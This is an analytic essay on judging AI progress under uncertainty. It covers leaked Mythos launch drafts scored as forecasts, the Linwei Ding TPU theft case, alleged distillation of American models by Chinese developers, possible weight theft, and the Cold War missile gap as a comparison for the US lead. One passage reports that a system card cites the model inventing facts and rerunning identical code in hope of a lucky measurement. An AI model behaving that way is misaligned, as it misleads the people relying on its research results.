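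For an analyst worried about attackers, access to a model mattered more than its score. Schneier (2026) noted in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that GPT-5.5 was generally available, which Mythos Preview never was. Later in the year, the two companies' scores were close again. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page lists 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber on a test of complete attacks, though it adds that the two scores came from different tasks.

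### Ahead of whose trend?

Anthropic had called the model a step change, and the model's system card gives some support for this. The company has its own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score. On that index, Anthropic's models improved 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast in the recent period as in the earlier one, depending on where the analysts divided the two. Anthropic warned that the error bars were large, because few tests were hard enough to measure the new model.

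A commenter on the LessWrong essay *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a statement by Anthropic that is easier to interpret. According to the statement, Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above Anthropic's own trend line, which had been rising by 13.6 points a year. At that rate, the model was about five months ahead of the trend. The company's next model, Opus 4.7, was back near the line.

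The result is different when the trend includes other companies. *How good is Mythos?* estimated Mythos's score on Epoch AI's public index at about 160 to 161.5, only one or two months ahead of the industry. Its uncertainty ranges included a score almost exactly on trend. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, makes the same point in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, citing a graph by the writer Ramez Naam on which the model is "not actually far off trend".

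Both readings can be correct. Anthropic's models had been behind the best ones in some areas, such as mathematics, so a large jump for Anthropic was a smaller one for the industry. An analyst estimating the capabilities of American AI as a whole should use the industry trend, and on that trend Mythos Preview was a modest surprise outside cybersecurity. Even this may overstate the surprise, because the essay dates Mythos Preview from its announcement and other models from their general release.

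The research organisation METR instead measures the length of software task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled human would need. It reported at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the true figure could be much higher. Marcus rightly objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar for real work, but METR has applied the same bar to every model.

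Outsiders had tried to predict this result. On launch day, Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, forecast 16 hours by comparing models' combined test scores with METR's earlier measurements. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated 87 hours. Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, had reached about 12 hours. If the task length doubles every four months, going from 12 to 16 hours takes about seven weeks of ordinary progress, and reaching 87 takes more than eleven months. METR's lower bound matches the trend but doesn't rule out the 87-hour estimate.

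### Price and release

The drafts were right about the price. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page lists $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, which LLM Stats, a website that tracks AI models, puts at five times the price of Opus 4.6. A company that wants few users can charge more than its costs require, so this only partly confirms that the model was expensive to run. Mythos 5, the improved version that Anthropic launched on 9 June, cost only $10 per million input tokens, according to *Anthropic Prices Claude Mythos 5 At $10 Per Million Tokens*. An analyst who had concluded in March that the cost would keep such models rare would have had to revise that conclusion within three months.

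The release also went much as planned. Anthropic first gave access for defensive security work to partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft and to more than 40 other organisations, and later added about 150 more. In June it released Claude Fable 5 to the general public, with safeguards that pass cybersecurity and biology requests to an older model. Mythos stayed restricted to vetted users.

### Scoring the drafts as forecasts

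To learn from a leak, an analyst should write down each claim in a form that later evidence can settle, and assign it a probability before that evidence arrives. The Brier score measures how accurate those probabilities were. It is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim proved true and 0 if it proved false. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

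A careful reader might have chosen the probabilities in the table on 27 March, but they were chosen in hindsight, so they are not a fair test.

| Claim | Probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic presents the model as a class above Opus | 95% | true | 0.0025 |
| It beats Opus 4.6 by ten points on at least one test each of coding, reasoning and cybersecurity | 85% | true | 0.0225 |
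| No public model matches it in independent cyber tests at launch | 65% | true | 0.1225 |
| It costs at least twice as much as Opus 4.6 | 85% | true | 0.0225 |
| A small group gets it first, for security work | 85% | true | 0.0225 |
| Anthropic releases it as Capybara, the name in the later draft | 60% | false | 0.36 |

The average is about 0.09. A reader who believed everything in the later draft would have scored 0.17, entirely because of the name. Without the name, that reader would have scored a perfect 0 and beaten the careful reader. The most trusting reader always scores best on a single accurate document, so the score is useful only over many leaks, including some that turned out to be wrong.

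Whether a claim is judged correct can also depend on its wording. "Far ahead" has no agreed meaning, and if the claim in the third row had been that the lead would last three months, AISI's puzzles and Epoch AI's index would have led to different verdicts.

### What the drafts left out

The Decoder's account of the drafts contains no test score, date of first use or training method. The date would have been immediately useful, because Anthropic's staff had already been working with an early version for a month when the drafts leaked. An analyst who assumed the capability first appeared at the time of the leak would have dated it a month too late.

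A rival would most have wanted to know what caused the improvement. In the system card, Anthropic attributes the gains it could identify to advances by its human researchers, but withholds the details as sensitive. Anthropic did not disclose the number of parameters either, according to LLM Stats. The price is a poor substitute for that number, since it fell by 60% in two months while the model got slightly better.

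The drafts, as reported, also don't mention how much the model was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which affects how soon a better one will follow. Technical staff surveyed for the system card estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that this less than doubled the overall pace of progress, because experiments also need computing power. It also said the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers, and gave examples of the model inventing facts and rerunning identical code in the hope of a lucky measurement. These are Anthropic's own judgements, though admitting the failures went against its interests.

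### How much to trust the next leak

The drafts proved genuine and mostly accurate, so an analyst should be much more willing to accept other files from the same exposed system as authentic. This is weak evidence about leaks from elsewhere, and it should only modestly increase trust even in Anthropic's future announcements.

Suppose an analyst thinks a company's launch drafts are either careful, with 90% of their claims true, or inflated, with 60% true, and considers both equally likely. Each true claim has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5. Counting all five of the drafts' claims about the model as independent successes gives 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, which raises the probability of "careful" from 50% to 88%. But Anthropic could make three of the claims true itself, by choosing the label, the price and the customers. Only the claims about the scores and the cyber lead could have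 turned out false against the company's wishes. Counting just those two gives a ratio of 2.25 and raises the probability of "careful" to 69%. The probability that the next claim is true then rises from 75% to 81%.

Even that increase applies only to similar documents. A draft announcement describes a model that customers will soon test, which limits how far its writers can exaggerate. An internal budget request or a plan for next year's model has no such check, even from the same company.

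## Stolen chip designs and copied outputs: what Chinese developers obtained

Outsiders could check the Mythos drafts against a product within weeks. A company that has lost material to a rival has a harder task because it knows exactly what it lost but can't see how the rival has used it. Assessing that use is called damage assessment, and it follows the four steps of access, possession, understanding and application. American AI companies have lost technical documents and, they say, millions of their models' answers. Some people in the industry suspect that thieves have taken the trained models too.

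### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Linwei Ding's theft from Google is unusually well documented because the case went to trial in January 2026. Google hired Ding in 2019 as a software engineer for its data centres, mainly to work on software that helps graphics chips (GPUs) run AI programs efficiently. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he copied text from internal documents into the Notes application on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. Google logged file transfers from its network, but this method helped him avoid immediate detection.

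Some of the files contained instruction sets and internal specifications for the tensor processing unit (TPU), the AI chip that Google designs for itself. Others described the machines Google builds from TPUs, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a custom network card.

Counts of the stolen files differ. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports more than 500 files according to prosecutors and more than 1,000 according to a later indictment. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that the government counted 1,255 documents, totaling about 14,000 pages. The jury had to study just over 100 documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).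 This shorter list is the better starting point for a damage assessment, since prosecutors presumably chose the documents they thought most valuable. Ding's lawyers argued that even these were not trade secrets.

The dates matter as much as the contents. Most of those in the table come from the indictment.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | Ding makes his first upload |
| June 2022 | Rongshu, a young Beijing company, offers to make him chief technology officer |
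| October 2022 to March 2023 | Ding is in China and meets investors for Rongshu |
| 2 May 2023 | The main series of uploads ends |
| By 30 May 2023 | Ding founds his own company, Zhisuan, in Shanghai |
| 24 November 2023 | He presents Zhisuan to investors in Beijing |
| 2 December 2023 | He uploads more files while in China, and Google soon notices |
| 8 December 2023 | He signs a statement that he has destroyed all his copies |
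| Later in December 2023 | He downloads the files to his personal computer |
| 29 December 2023 | Google learns of the Beijing presentation and finds the earlier uploads |
| 6 January 2024 | The FBI searches his home, the day before his booked flight to Beijing |

The jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires that the thief intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government. On 20 August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him of the espionage counts. According to the judge's reasons, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), nothing at the trial had indicated that Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government or that he meant to give it the secrets. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 he wanted "to make money off the Chinese government",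 months after the uploads for which the jury convicted him had ended.

A criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, so an acquittal doesn't mean that the charge was improbable. An analyst can usefully report that something has a 30% chance of being true. But the judge's description of the evidence is useful to courts and analysts alike, and it contradicts some published accounts of the case. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief written for a Washington advocacy group, stated in April that the jury had convicted Ding of collaborating with Chinese intelligence officers. Even the original verdict didn't establish that, because Chhabria had ruled before the trial that the espionage law does not require a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft, as Courthouse News reported.

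On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. The standard range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, and the judge thought this too low for what he called a systematic and brazen theft. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* had predicted that the sentence would depend on the value of the stolen material and on whether Ding meant to use it commercially. The low range suggests that the court did not count a large financial loss, which is some evidence about the damage to Google. It is not a measure of what a rival could learn from the chip designs, which could be a great deal even if Google lost no sales.

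### Who could have used the files

Ding's job gave him access to the files, and the FBI found them in his account, so he also had possession. The evidence doesn't show that anyone else in China possessed them. The Wire China reported from the trial that prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the files to anybody, or even opened them after uploading them. His download in December 2023 shows that he still wanted them, but not that he read them.

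| Possible recipient | Possession | Understanding | Application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding himself | proved | likely for GPU software, less certain for chip design | not shown |
| Rongshu | not shown | Ding could have explained some of the contents | not shown |
| Zhisuan | its founder had the files | through Ding, and not shown for his staff | planned |
| Chinese government | not shown | not shown | not shown |

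The lack of evidence that Ding shared the files means more than it would in most cases, because investigators had his devices and the contents of both his cloud accounts, and prosecutors had good reason to look for a recipient. Suppose an analyst starts with an even chance that he gave the files to someone in China, and thinks the search had a 70% chance of finding signs of it if he did. Finding none lowers the probability to about 23%. It can't go much lower, because Ding could have shown someone a page on his screen or explained a design from memory, which might leave no trace.

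What Ding could explain from memory may be the more serious loss. Rongshu was developing software to speed up AI work on GPUs, which was close to his job at Google. It offered him about $14,800 a month plus company stock, and the first emails about the job cited in the indictment came 23 days after his first upload. A start-up might well pay that much for an experienced engineer who brought no stolen papers, since much of what such a person knows isn't written down in them. The TPU files could have taught Ding more, because his own work was mainly on GPUs, but they would also have been harder to use. Making a similar chip takes a team of designers and a factory willing to produce it, and neither Rongshu nor Zhisuan was a chip maker.

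The strongest evidence of a plan to use the stolen material is a document that Ding sent to a Zhisuan chat group in November 2023. It mentions the team's experience with Google's "ten-thousand-card" computing platform and continues, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". This could refer to his years of legitimate work at Google or to the theft, though it is often quoted as a boast about the theft. Like the GoLaxy pitches, the document came from someone seeking money, and Ding sent it five days after appearing before investors. Replicating the platform would also have required ten thousand chips, which a start-up with seed funding did not have.

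Chhabria's order, as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, uses the words "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", which seem to conflict with the "systematic" theft he described at sentencing. Both descriptions may be right if Ding copied the files methodically but had only a vague idea of what to do with them. An analyst estimating the rival's gain from the files should probably put it near zero for any Chinese organisation, and somewhat higher for Ding's own ability to build such systems.

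### What the companies and agencies say they detected

A developer can copy a model's answers without help from an insider. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run. The dispute is over developers who collect answers from another company's model against its terms of service, often through false accounts.

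Accusations against Chinese developers began in earnest after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Mahmood recounts that a US House committee concluded that year that DeepSeek had "highly likely" used unlawful distillation of OpenAI's models. One piece of public evidence was that a DeepSeek model often identified itself to users as ChatGPT. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the web was by then full of conversations copied from ChatGPT, and the model could have learned to do this from them without anyone at DeepSeek querying OpenAI's service.

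In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, Fox News reported. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these, and the other two together for roughly 3 million. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer might make in a few weeks, so a single account would have looked normal. Anthropic must have identified the campaigns from patterns across many accounts.

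Mahmood quotes OpenAI's account of "multi-stage pipelines" in which developers generate artificial data, clean it on a large scale and then train the student model to prefer better answers. OpenAI could observe only part of this directly. For example, it could see a request to grade two answers, but it had to infer what the sender did with the grade.

Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes an April White House memo in which Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models. On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint warning that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said these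 companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024.

CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that federal agencies listed 18 American models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, that Moonshot had allegedly used to train Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. The agencies thought Beijing tacitly encouraged distillation without directing it. They also claimed that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategies.

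The exchanges took place on the American companies' servers, so much of the agencies' evidence probably came from those companies, though the agencies may also have intelligence of their own, such as intercepted messages. An analyst should therefore not count the September warning as fully independent of the February disclosures. The companies also compete with the developers they accuse and would benefit from tighter rules against them.

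Chinese denials are no easier to weigh. China's embassy called the White House's claim "pure slander", in the words of a PC Gamer headline. Beijing accused Washington of "hegemonism" and said that American firms did similar things. Moonshot said in late July that Kimi K3 was the result of proprietary innovations. A company in its position would deny the charge whether or not it was true, so the denial has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Moonshot's statement is also consistent with the logs, because its engineers could have collected many answers from Claude and still produced most of K3's ability through their own work.

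Release dates place some limits on the charges. According to CyberScoop's summary, the agencies accuse DeepSeek of using Grok 4, among other models, to help train R1 and "R3", presumably a slip for V3. But xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, half a year after R1, so its answers can't have helped to train the original version. The agencies may have meant later versions. The dates also narrow the charge about Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Moonshot presented Kimi K3 in mid-July. If its engineers used Fable 5 at all, they had about five weeks, enough for some post-training but not for the months of pre-training that come first.

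### Why logs do not show how much the copier gained

Anthropic's logs contain the account, time, question and answer for each exchange. Anthropic can tell from them that somebody asked Claude for thousands of worked solutions to programming problems, but not how many of the answers the other company kept, which model it trained on them, or how well that model would have done without them.

Some of the traffic may not have been for training, since developers also test rival models to compare them with their own, and their programmers use foreign coding assistants for everyday work. However, Anthropic's count leaves out accounts it failed to detect and answers that Chinese companies bought from middlemen. The logs therefore give a fairly good minimum for suspicious traffic, but no minimum or maximum for how much the student model improved.

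The volume of data is also a poor guide to how much a developer gained, because even a tiny share of training tokens could improve a model considerably. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 1,500 tokens, they would total 24 billion tokens, about 0.16% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek pre-trained V3. That would add little to pre-training but would be a very large collection for post-training, where a few hundred thousand well-chosen examples could improve a model more than the rest combined. A strong model's answers can also replace some of the labelled data that Liang told investors Chinese companies lacked.

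Nobody could have worked out from Anthropic's logs which Chinese developers were ahead. MiniMax had over 80% of the traffic that Anthropic counted, but the Chinese models that most worried American testers in the summer of 2026 were Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Z.ai wasn't among the three companies in Anthropic's disclosure. Z.ai and Moonshot may have distilled other models or chosen better questions.

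Mahmood instead infers the gain from the lag between the two countries. Since early 2025 the best Chinese models have followed the best American ones by a few months, and he argues that a repeated cycle of distillation and release explains this steady lag better than independent innovation does. He adds that without distillation the American lead might be far larger than seven months. He may be right, but a steady lag would also appear if Chinese developers learned from published research, or if both sides improved at a similar rate and the Chinese side had fewer chips. The lag fits these explanations about equally well, so it hardly helps an analyst choose between them.

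An experiment would be better, and Anthropic has the questions and answers it believes MiniMax collected. It could take a Chinese open-weight model from before the campaign, train one copy on those answers and another on the same number of answers from freely available sources, and compare the two on tests that neither had seen. Gupta and colleagues did something similar with the warship images. The result would depend on the starting model, because a strong one has less to learn, and on how well MiniMax filtered its data. Even so, policymakers would learn much more from a range based on several starting models than from the figure of 16 million.

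The gain should then be expressed as time saved, which can't exceed the time MiniMax would have needed to get equally good examples another way. A copier can also lose part of the gain later. When the copied model improves, the copier has to collect new answers, and the American company can make this slower and more expensive by blocking the old accounts.

### What Chinese military papers reveal

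Researchers who distil American models sometimes describe the work in papers and patents, which leaves much less guesswork about who did what. In the summer of 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents for an article that NDTV republished. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, had analysed over 60 of the papers, and Reuters found about two dozen more cases with links to the military.

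In the most striking case, researchers from Unit 96941 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write summaries of software code. They then trained a Chinese model on the summaries that could run entirely inside military networks, because they considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. Reuters describes the code as sensitive, but if the researchers followed their own rule, the code they sent to OpenAI was not classified.

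Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to produce training data for a model that sorts social media posts for monitoring and censorship. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, so the researchers presumably used it through an intermediary.

Other papers in the review describe distillation, but Reuters does not name an American teacher model for them. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology shrank an image-processing model so that it could run on drones. Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences did something similar for recognising targets in simulated naval operations. This is ordinary engineering for small computers, and the teacher may well have been the researchers' own model. The review's total of more than 80 is therefore not a count of American models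 copied. Another paper, from the Army Engineering University, treats distillation as a threat and proposes ways to stop outsiders from copying a model through its public answers.

GPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and Claude 3 Haiku from March 2024, so both were old by the time of the review. Publication alone causes much of the delay, so the models' age is weak evidence that the Chinese military is years behind. Researchers have to run an experiment, write it up and wait for reviewers, and patent offices normally keep an application secret for 18 months. Summarising code or sorting posts also doesn't require the best model, and Haiku was the cheapest of its generation. The unit's paper came out in 2025, when much better models were available, but the unit may have kept the model it started with.

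Secrecy distorts the sample further, because a team that used a frontier model to plan real cyberattacks would not publish the fact, while a university group needs publications for promotion. The papers therefore show only the minimum that Chinese military researchers have tried. They also can't show how common the practice is without a count of similar papers that used only Chinese models. Cheung believes that the researchers are systematically capturing the reasoning steps of Western models. The examples involving GPT-3.5 and Haiku don't fit that description well, since one model produced summaries and the other produced training data for a classifier.

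The papers are good evidence that military researchers had access to American models, kept their answers and used them to train something. They describe experiments, but seldom mention whether a unit adopted the result. SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026) went much further, claiming that distillation had given China numerous models that match OpenAI's and Anthropic's most advanced ones. The Reuters article it summarised contains nearly the opposite claim. In it, Trevor Koverko, co-founder of the AI data company Sapien, says that distilled models remain less capable than their teachers and that distillation transfers selected capabilities. His description fits the published cases well, but a developer that combines a teacher's answers with its own training may surpass the teacher at a particular task.

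### Have thieves taken model weights?

Stealing a model's weights would make most of this unnecessary, because the thief could run the whole model immediately. Running a model takes much less hardware than training it. If the leaked figures are right, GPT-4's parameters would take up 1.8 terabytes in an 8-bit format, which would fit on three or four servers with eight H100s each.

The public evidence consists of attempts and suspicions. OpenAI reported that a Chinese hacking group it calls SweetSpecter had been trying since at least 2024 to get into the company, the first of the four steps, by spear phishing (sending deceptive messages tailored to particular employees). Mahmood also cites a 2025 report based on interviews with people at American AI companies. Some of them believed that foreign states regularly stole the weights of frontier models, and researchers at one company joked that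 it was the leading Chinese AI laboratory because someone was probably spying on all its work. People who work at a company know how carelessly it handles its secrets but don't necessarily know who has taken them, and they could make such a joke even if nothing had been stolen.

Descriptions of the companies' security make the suspicion reasonable. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or internal barriers. He had fallen out with OpenAI, by some accounts partly over security. His description is evidence that a theft would have been feasible then, but it is weak evidence about the companies' defences in late 2026.

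No theft of a leading American model's weights is publicly known, but this is weak evidence that none has occurred. For the public to learn of a theft, the company must notice it and then somebody must disclose it. Suppose companies notice 40% of thefts and 30% of those are then disclosed. The public would hear of only 12% of thefts. An analyst who started with a 30% probability that a theft had occurred would lower it only to 27% after hearing nothing. If both rates were 90%, hearing nothing would lower it to about 8%.

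Ding's case suggests that the lower figures are closer to the truth, at least for documents. Google logged transfers, ran automated checks and had a security team, but it still took 19 months from his first upload to find the main series of uploads. It searched his history only after learning that he had presented his own company in Beijing. Ding was also careless. He asked a colleague to scan his badge in front of a security camera, and he uploaded more files from China. Thieves who make fewer mistakes are less likely to appear in court records, so the known cases probably make detection look easier than it is.

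Weights should be easier to protect than documents because they are much larger. Ding's 14,000 pages would fit on a memory stick. In a 16-bit format, GPT-4's weights would fill 3.6 terabytes and take more than three days to send over a connection of 100 megabits a second, which gives a company time to notice. But a thief could send them in small pieces over several months, and an insider could carry them out on a few disks.

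A company that notices a theft may not disclose it. It may fear for its contracts or share price, and investigators may ask it to keep quiet while they follow the thief. Mahmood reports that security staff at AI companies say they were discouraged from telling policymakers about serious weaknesses. A state that had stolen a model would also have reason to keep quiet, since announcing the theft would prompt the victim to fix its security. The state could also run the stolen model on its own servers and train other models on its outputs, a form of distillation that would leave no logs at the American company.

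The distillation campaigns are better evidence than the silence. If Anthropic is right, MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek ran thousands of false accounts to collect Claude's answers, at constant risk of losing access. A company that already had Claude's weights could have generated those answers privately. The campaigns therefore make it less likely that these three had the weights of the models they were querying. They are much weaker evidence about Chinese intelligence services, which might keep a stolen model for their own use without telling the companies.

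## From estimate to policy: missile counts and the American lead in AI

Governments often have to act before they have a good estimate. Between 1957 and 1961, American leaders planned their nuclear forces around forecasts of Soviet missiles that nobody in the West could count. In 2026 policymakers face a similar problem in judging whether American AI companies can slow down without losing their lead over China. The true number of Soviet missiles eventually became public, as did what the United States had done in the meantime.

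### Forecasts of a Soviet missile force

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had flown an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and within weeks it launched the first satellite. American intelligence, which had expected the first Soviet atomic bomb about four years later than it came, now overestimated Soviet progress. In December 1957, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), analysts forecast that the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs between mid-1960 and mid-1961. The United States expected to have far fewer, and the difference became known as the missile gap.

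The figure of 500 had a doubtful history. In the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, a panel discussion, the journalist Fred Kaplan recalled an earlier scare in which analysts expected 500 Soviet bombers by 1961. CIA economists showed that Soviet factories could not be building nearly that many. Other analysts decided that the Soviets must have switched to missiles, and kept 500 as their estimate.

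By February 1960 the forecasts had come down, and analysts were counting launchers instead of missiles. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011) compares that month's estimate with the numbers established later.

| Date | Actual number of launchers | Main forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
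| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The analysts knew the missile itself quite well, because they could monitor its test flights and had photographs of the test range. A panel of outside experts correctly estimated the weights of the missile and its warhead. But the analysts had almost no evidence of how many missiles the Soviets were making or where they were putting them, so they inferred the answers from what Soviet industry could do and what Soviet leaders presumably wanted. In June 1959, CIA analysts even accepted as fact the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's claim that his country was mass-producing ICBMs.

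American analysts revised their view when the Soviet tests came slowly. The outside panel had expected 20 to 30 launches between November 1958 and July 1959, but by late August it had counted only 15. It concluded that the programme was moving at a deliberate pace, and the analysts dropped the idea of a crash effort from the official estimates. They still assumed that the Soviets would deploy the missile they were testing, the SS-6, in large numbers. But Soviet leaders had apparently decided around 1958 to build only a few and wait for a smaller successor, because the SS-6 was bulky and its fuel could not stay in the missile for long.

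In the spring of 1960, a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range at Tyuratam. According to CIA's review, the estimators refused to treat a lack of firm evidence as a sign that there were no missiles. This was partly reasonable, since U-2 spy planes had photographed only some of the country, but the lack of evidence should have counted for something. If the planes had covered a quarter of the likely areas and the Soviets had built ten launch complexes in random places, the chance of missing all ten would have been about 6%. With only one complex, it would have been 75%, so finding nothing would favour one complex over ten by about 13 to 1. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, calculated that a force of 500 missiles might need up to 500,000 construction workers, who would have been hard to hide.

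The forecasts diverged. In August 1960, the Army and Navy expected 200 Soviet ICBMs in mid-1963, the CIA's director expected 400, and the Air Force expected 700. The Air Force's figure helped its case for more American bombers and missiles. But the Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so a low figure helped them too. A reader in 1960 could have suspected bias on both sides and still not known whose forecast was closer to the truth.

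Sherman Kent chaired the board responsible for the estimates. In a draft briefing note of February 1961, he wrote that the evidence on production and deployment was so fragmentary that the analysts would have preferred to give no numbers. They gave numbers anyway because the ICBM was the one threat to which the United States had no answer.

### Satellites and a spy's papers

On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 that was on its way to photograph two suspected launch sites, and the flights over their territory ended. In August an American Corona satellite returned the first usable film from space, and a December mission covered an ICBM site for the first time. By the summer of 1961 the pictures were good enough to show the Soviets building sites for a new missile.

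Analysts had learned of that missile partly because it exploded during a launch at Tyuratam in October 1960. Moscow Radio reported that the commander of the Soviet missile forces had died in an air crash. CIA analysts noticed an unusual number of flights into Tyuratam, followed by three months without any launches, and only gradually worked out what had happened.

The secret documents came from Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who contacted the CIA and the British in August 1960. Over two years he supplied about 5,000 pages in Russian, including a top-secret bulletin of the missile forces. In a report of 16 May 1961, he called the missile gap a hoax and said the Soviet ICBM programme was practically non-existent.

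Parkinson and Potter judge that Penkovsky's word alone could not have settled the question. The Soviets might have sent him to hide a large force. Much of what he supplied dealt with organisation, readiness and strategy, and contained little direct information on the number of launchers. The satellite pictures were valuable because they didn't depend on his honesty. Both sources could have been wrong, but they were unlikely to be wrong in the same way for the same reason.

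The official estimate followed slowly. In June 1961 it was still 50 to 100 launchers, while the Army and Navy said "a few" and the Air Force said at least 120. A memo of 6 September, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, called the 50 to 100 "probably too high". Two weeks later, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which the same office reprinted, put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers.

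Even this estimate was at least two and a half times the true number. The analysts thought they had good coverage of just over half the areas where the Soviets were most likely to put ICBMs, and they allowed for a few sites they had missed. Their forecast for mid-1963 was much more accurate. They expected 75 to 125 launchers, and the Soviets had 91. The Air Force dissented and predicted about 250. The analysts also kept their estimate of 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of which could reach Europe, so the Soviet Union was weaker than expected only in the weapons that could reach America.

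### What Washington had already decided

John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and he acted before the estimate was corrected. In his first State of the Union message, in January 1961, he said he had ordered faster work on the whole missile programme. U.S. Naval Institute (1961) reports that the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, planned to speed up Polaris, a submarine-launched missile, by nine to ten months. In March, Kennedy (1961) presented the results of a review of American forces and made further requests in *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget*. According to Time's *Action in the E Ring*, he wanted ten more Polaris submarines, 150 more Minuteman missiles and a standby production line for Minuteman. The Air Force Historical Foundation adds that he asked to keep half of the strategic bombers on ground alert.

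All this happened about six months before the September estimate, but bad intelligence was only part of the reason for the build-up. Kennedy also cut some weapons, including two squadrons of Titan missiles. Officials had begun to play down the gap by February, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. Submarines also made sense however many missiles the Soviets had, because they could survive a surprise attack by ten or by two hundred. The case for the standby production line depended much more on the Soviets having a large force.

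The correction didn't reverse the build-up either. McNamara's *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967) lists 1,000 Minuteman launchers and 656 launchers on 41 Polaris submarines. By then the Soviets were also building many more ICBMs, so the two governments were no longer reacting only to the estimates of 1960.

Much of the public alarm arose because journalists and politicians made the mistake of comparing the number of missiles the Soviets might build with the number the United States planned to build. Time's *The Coming Missile Gap*, for example, projected about 100 Soviet missiles and 72 American ones by mid-1961. In January 1960 Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that the estimates would now describe what the Soviets would probably do, and some senators suspected that the change was a trick to make the gap disappear. The Arms Control Association says that the United States never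 had fewer deployed ICBMs than the Soviet Union during these years.

### How large is the American lead in AI?

People who discuss slowing down AI also compare different things. The lead is how long it takes one side to match the other side's best model. The table gives several measurements of it, including one from the leaked DeepSeek transcript.

| Basis | American lead | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
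| Epoch AI's capabilities index | 7 months on average since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 | the best models of both countries on many tests |
| CAISI's tests, spring 2026 | about 8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Tests that DeepSeek reported | about 2 months | the same model |
| AISI's simulated company network, July 2026 | about 3 to 5 months | Kimi K3, hacking only |
| Liang Wenfeng to investors, May 2026 | 6 to 24 months | not stated |

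The range of three to five months can be roughly calculated from AISI's results, though AISI did not publish it. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on the simulated network in July, about as many as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. But Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack once, which no model had done before Mythos Preview in April. The lag is therefore about five months when measured by average progress and about three when measured by best attempt.

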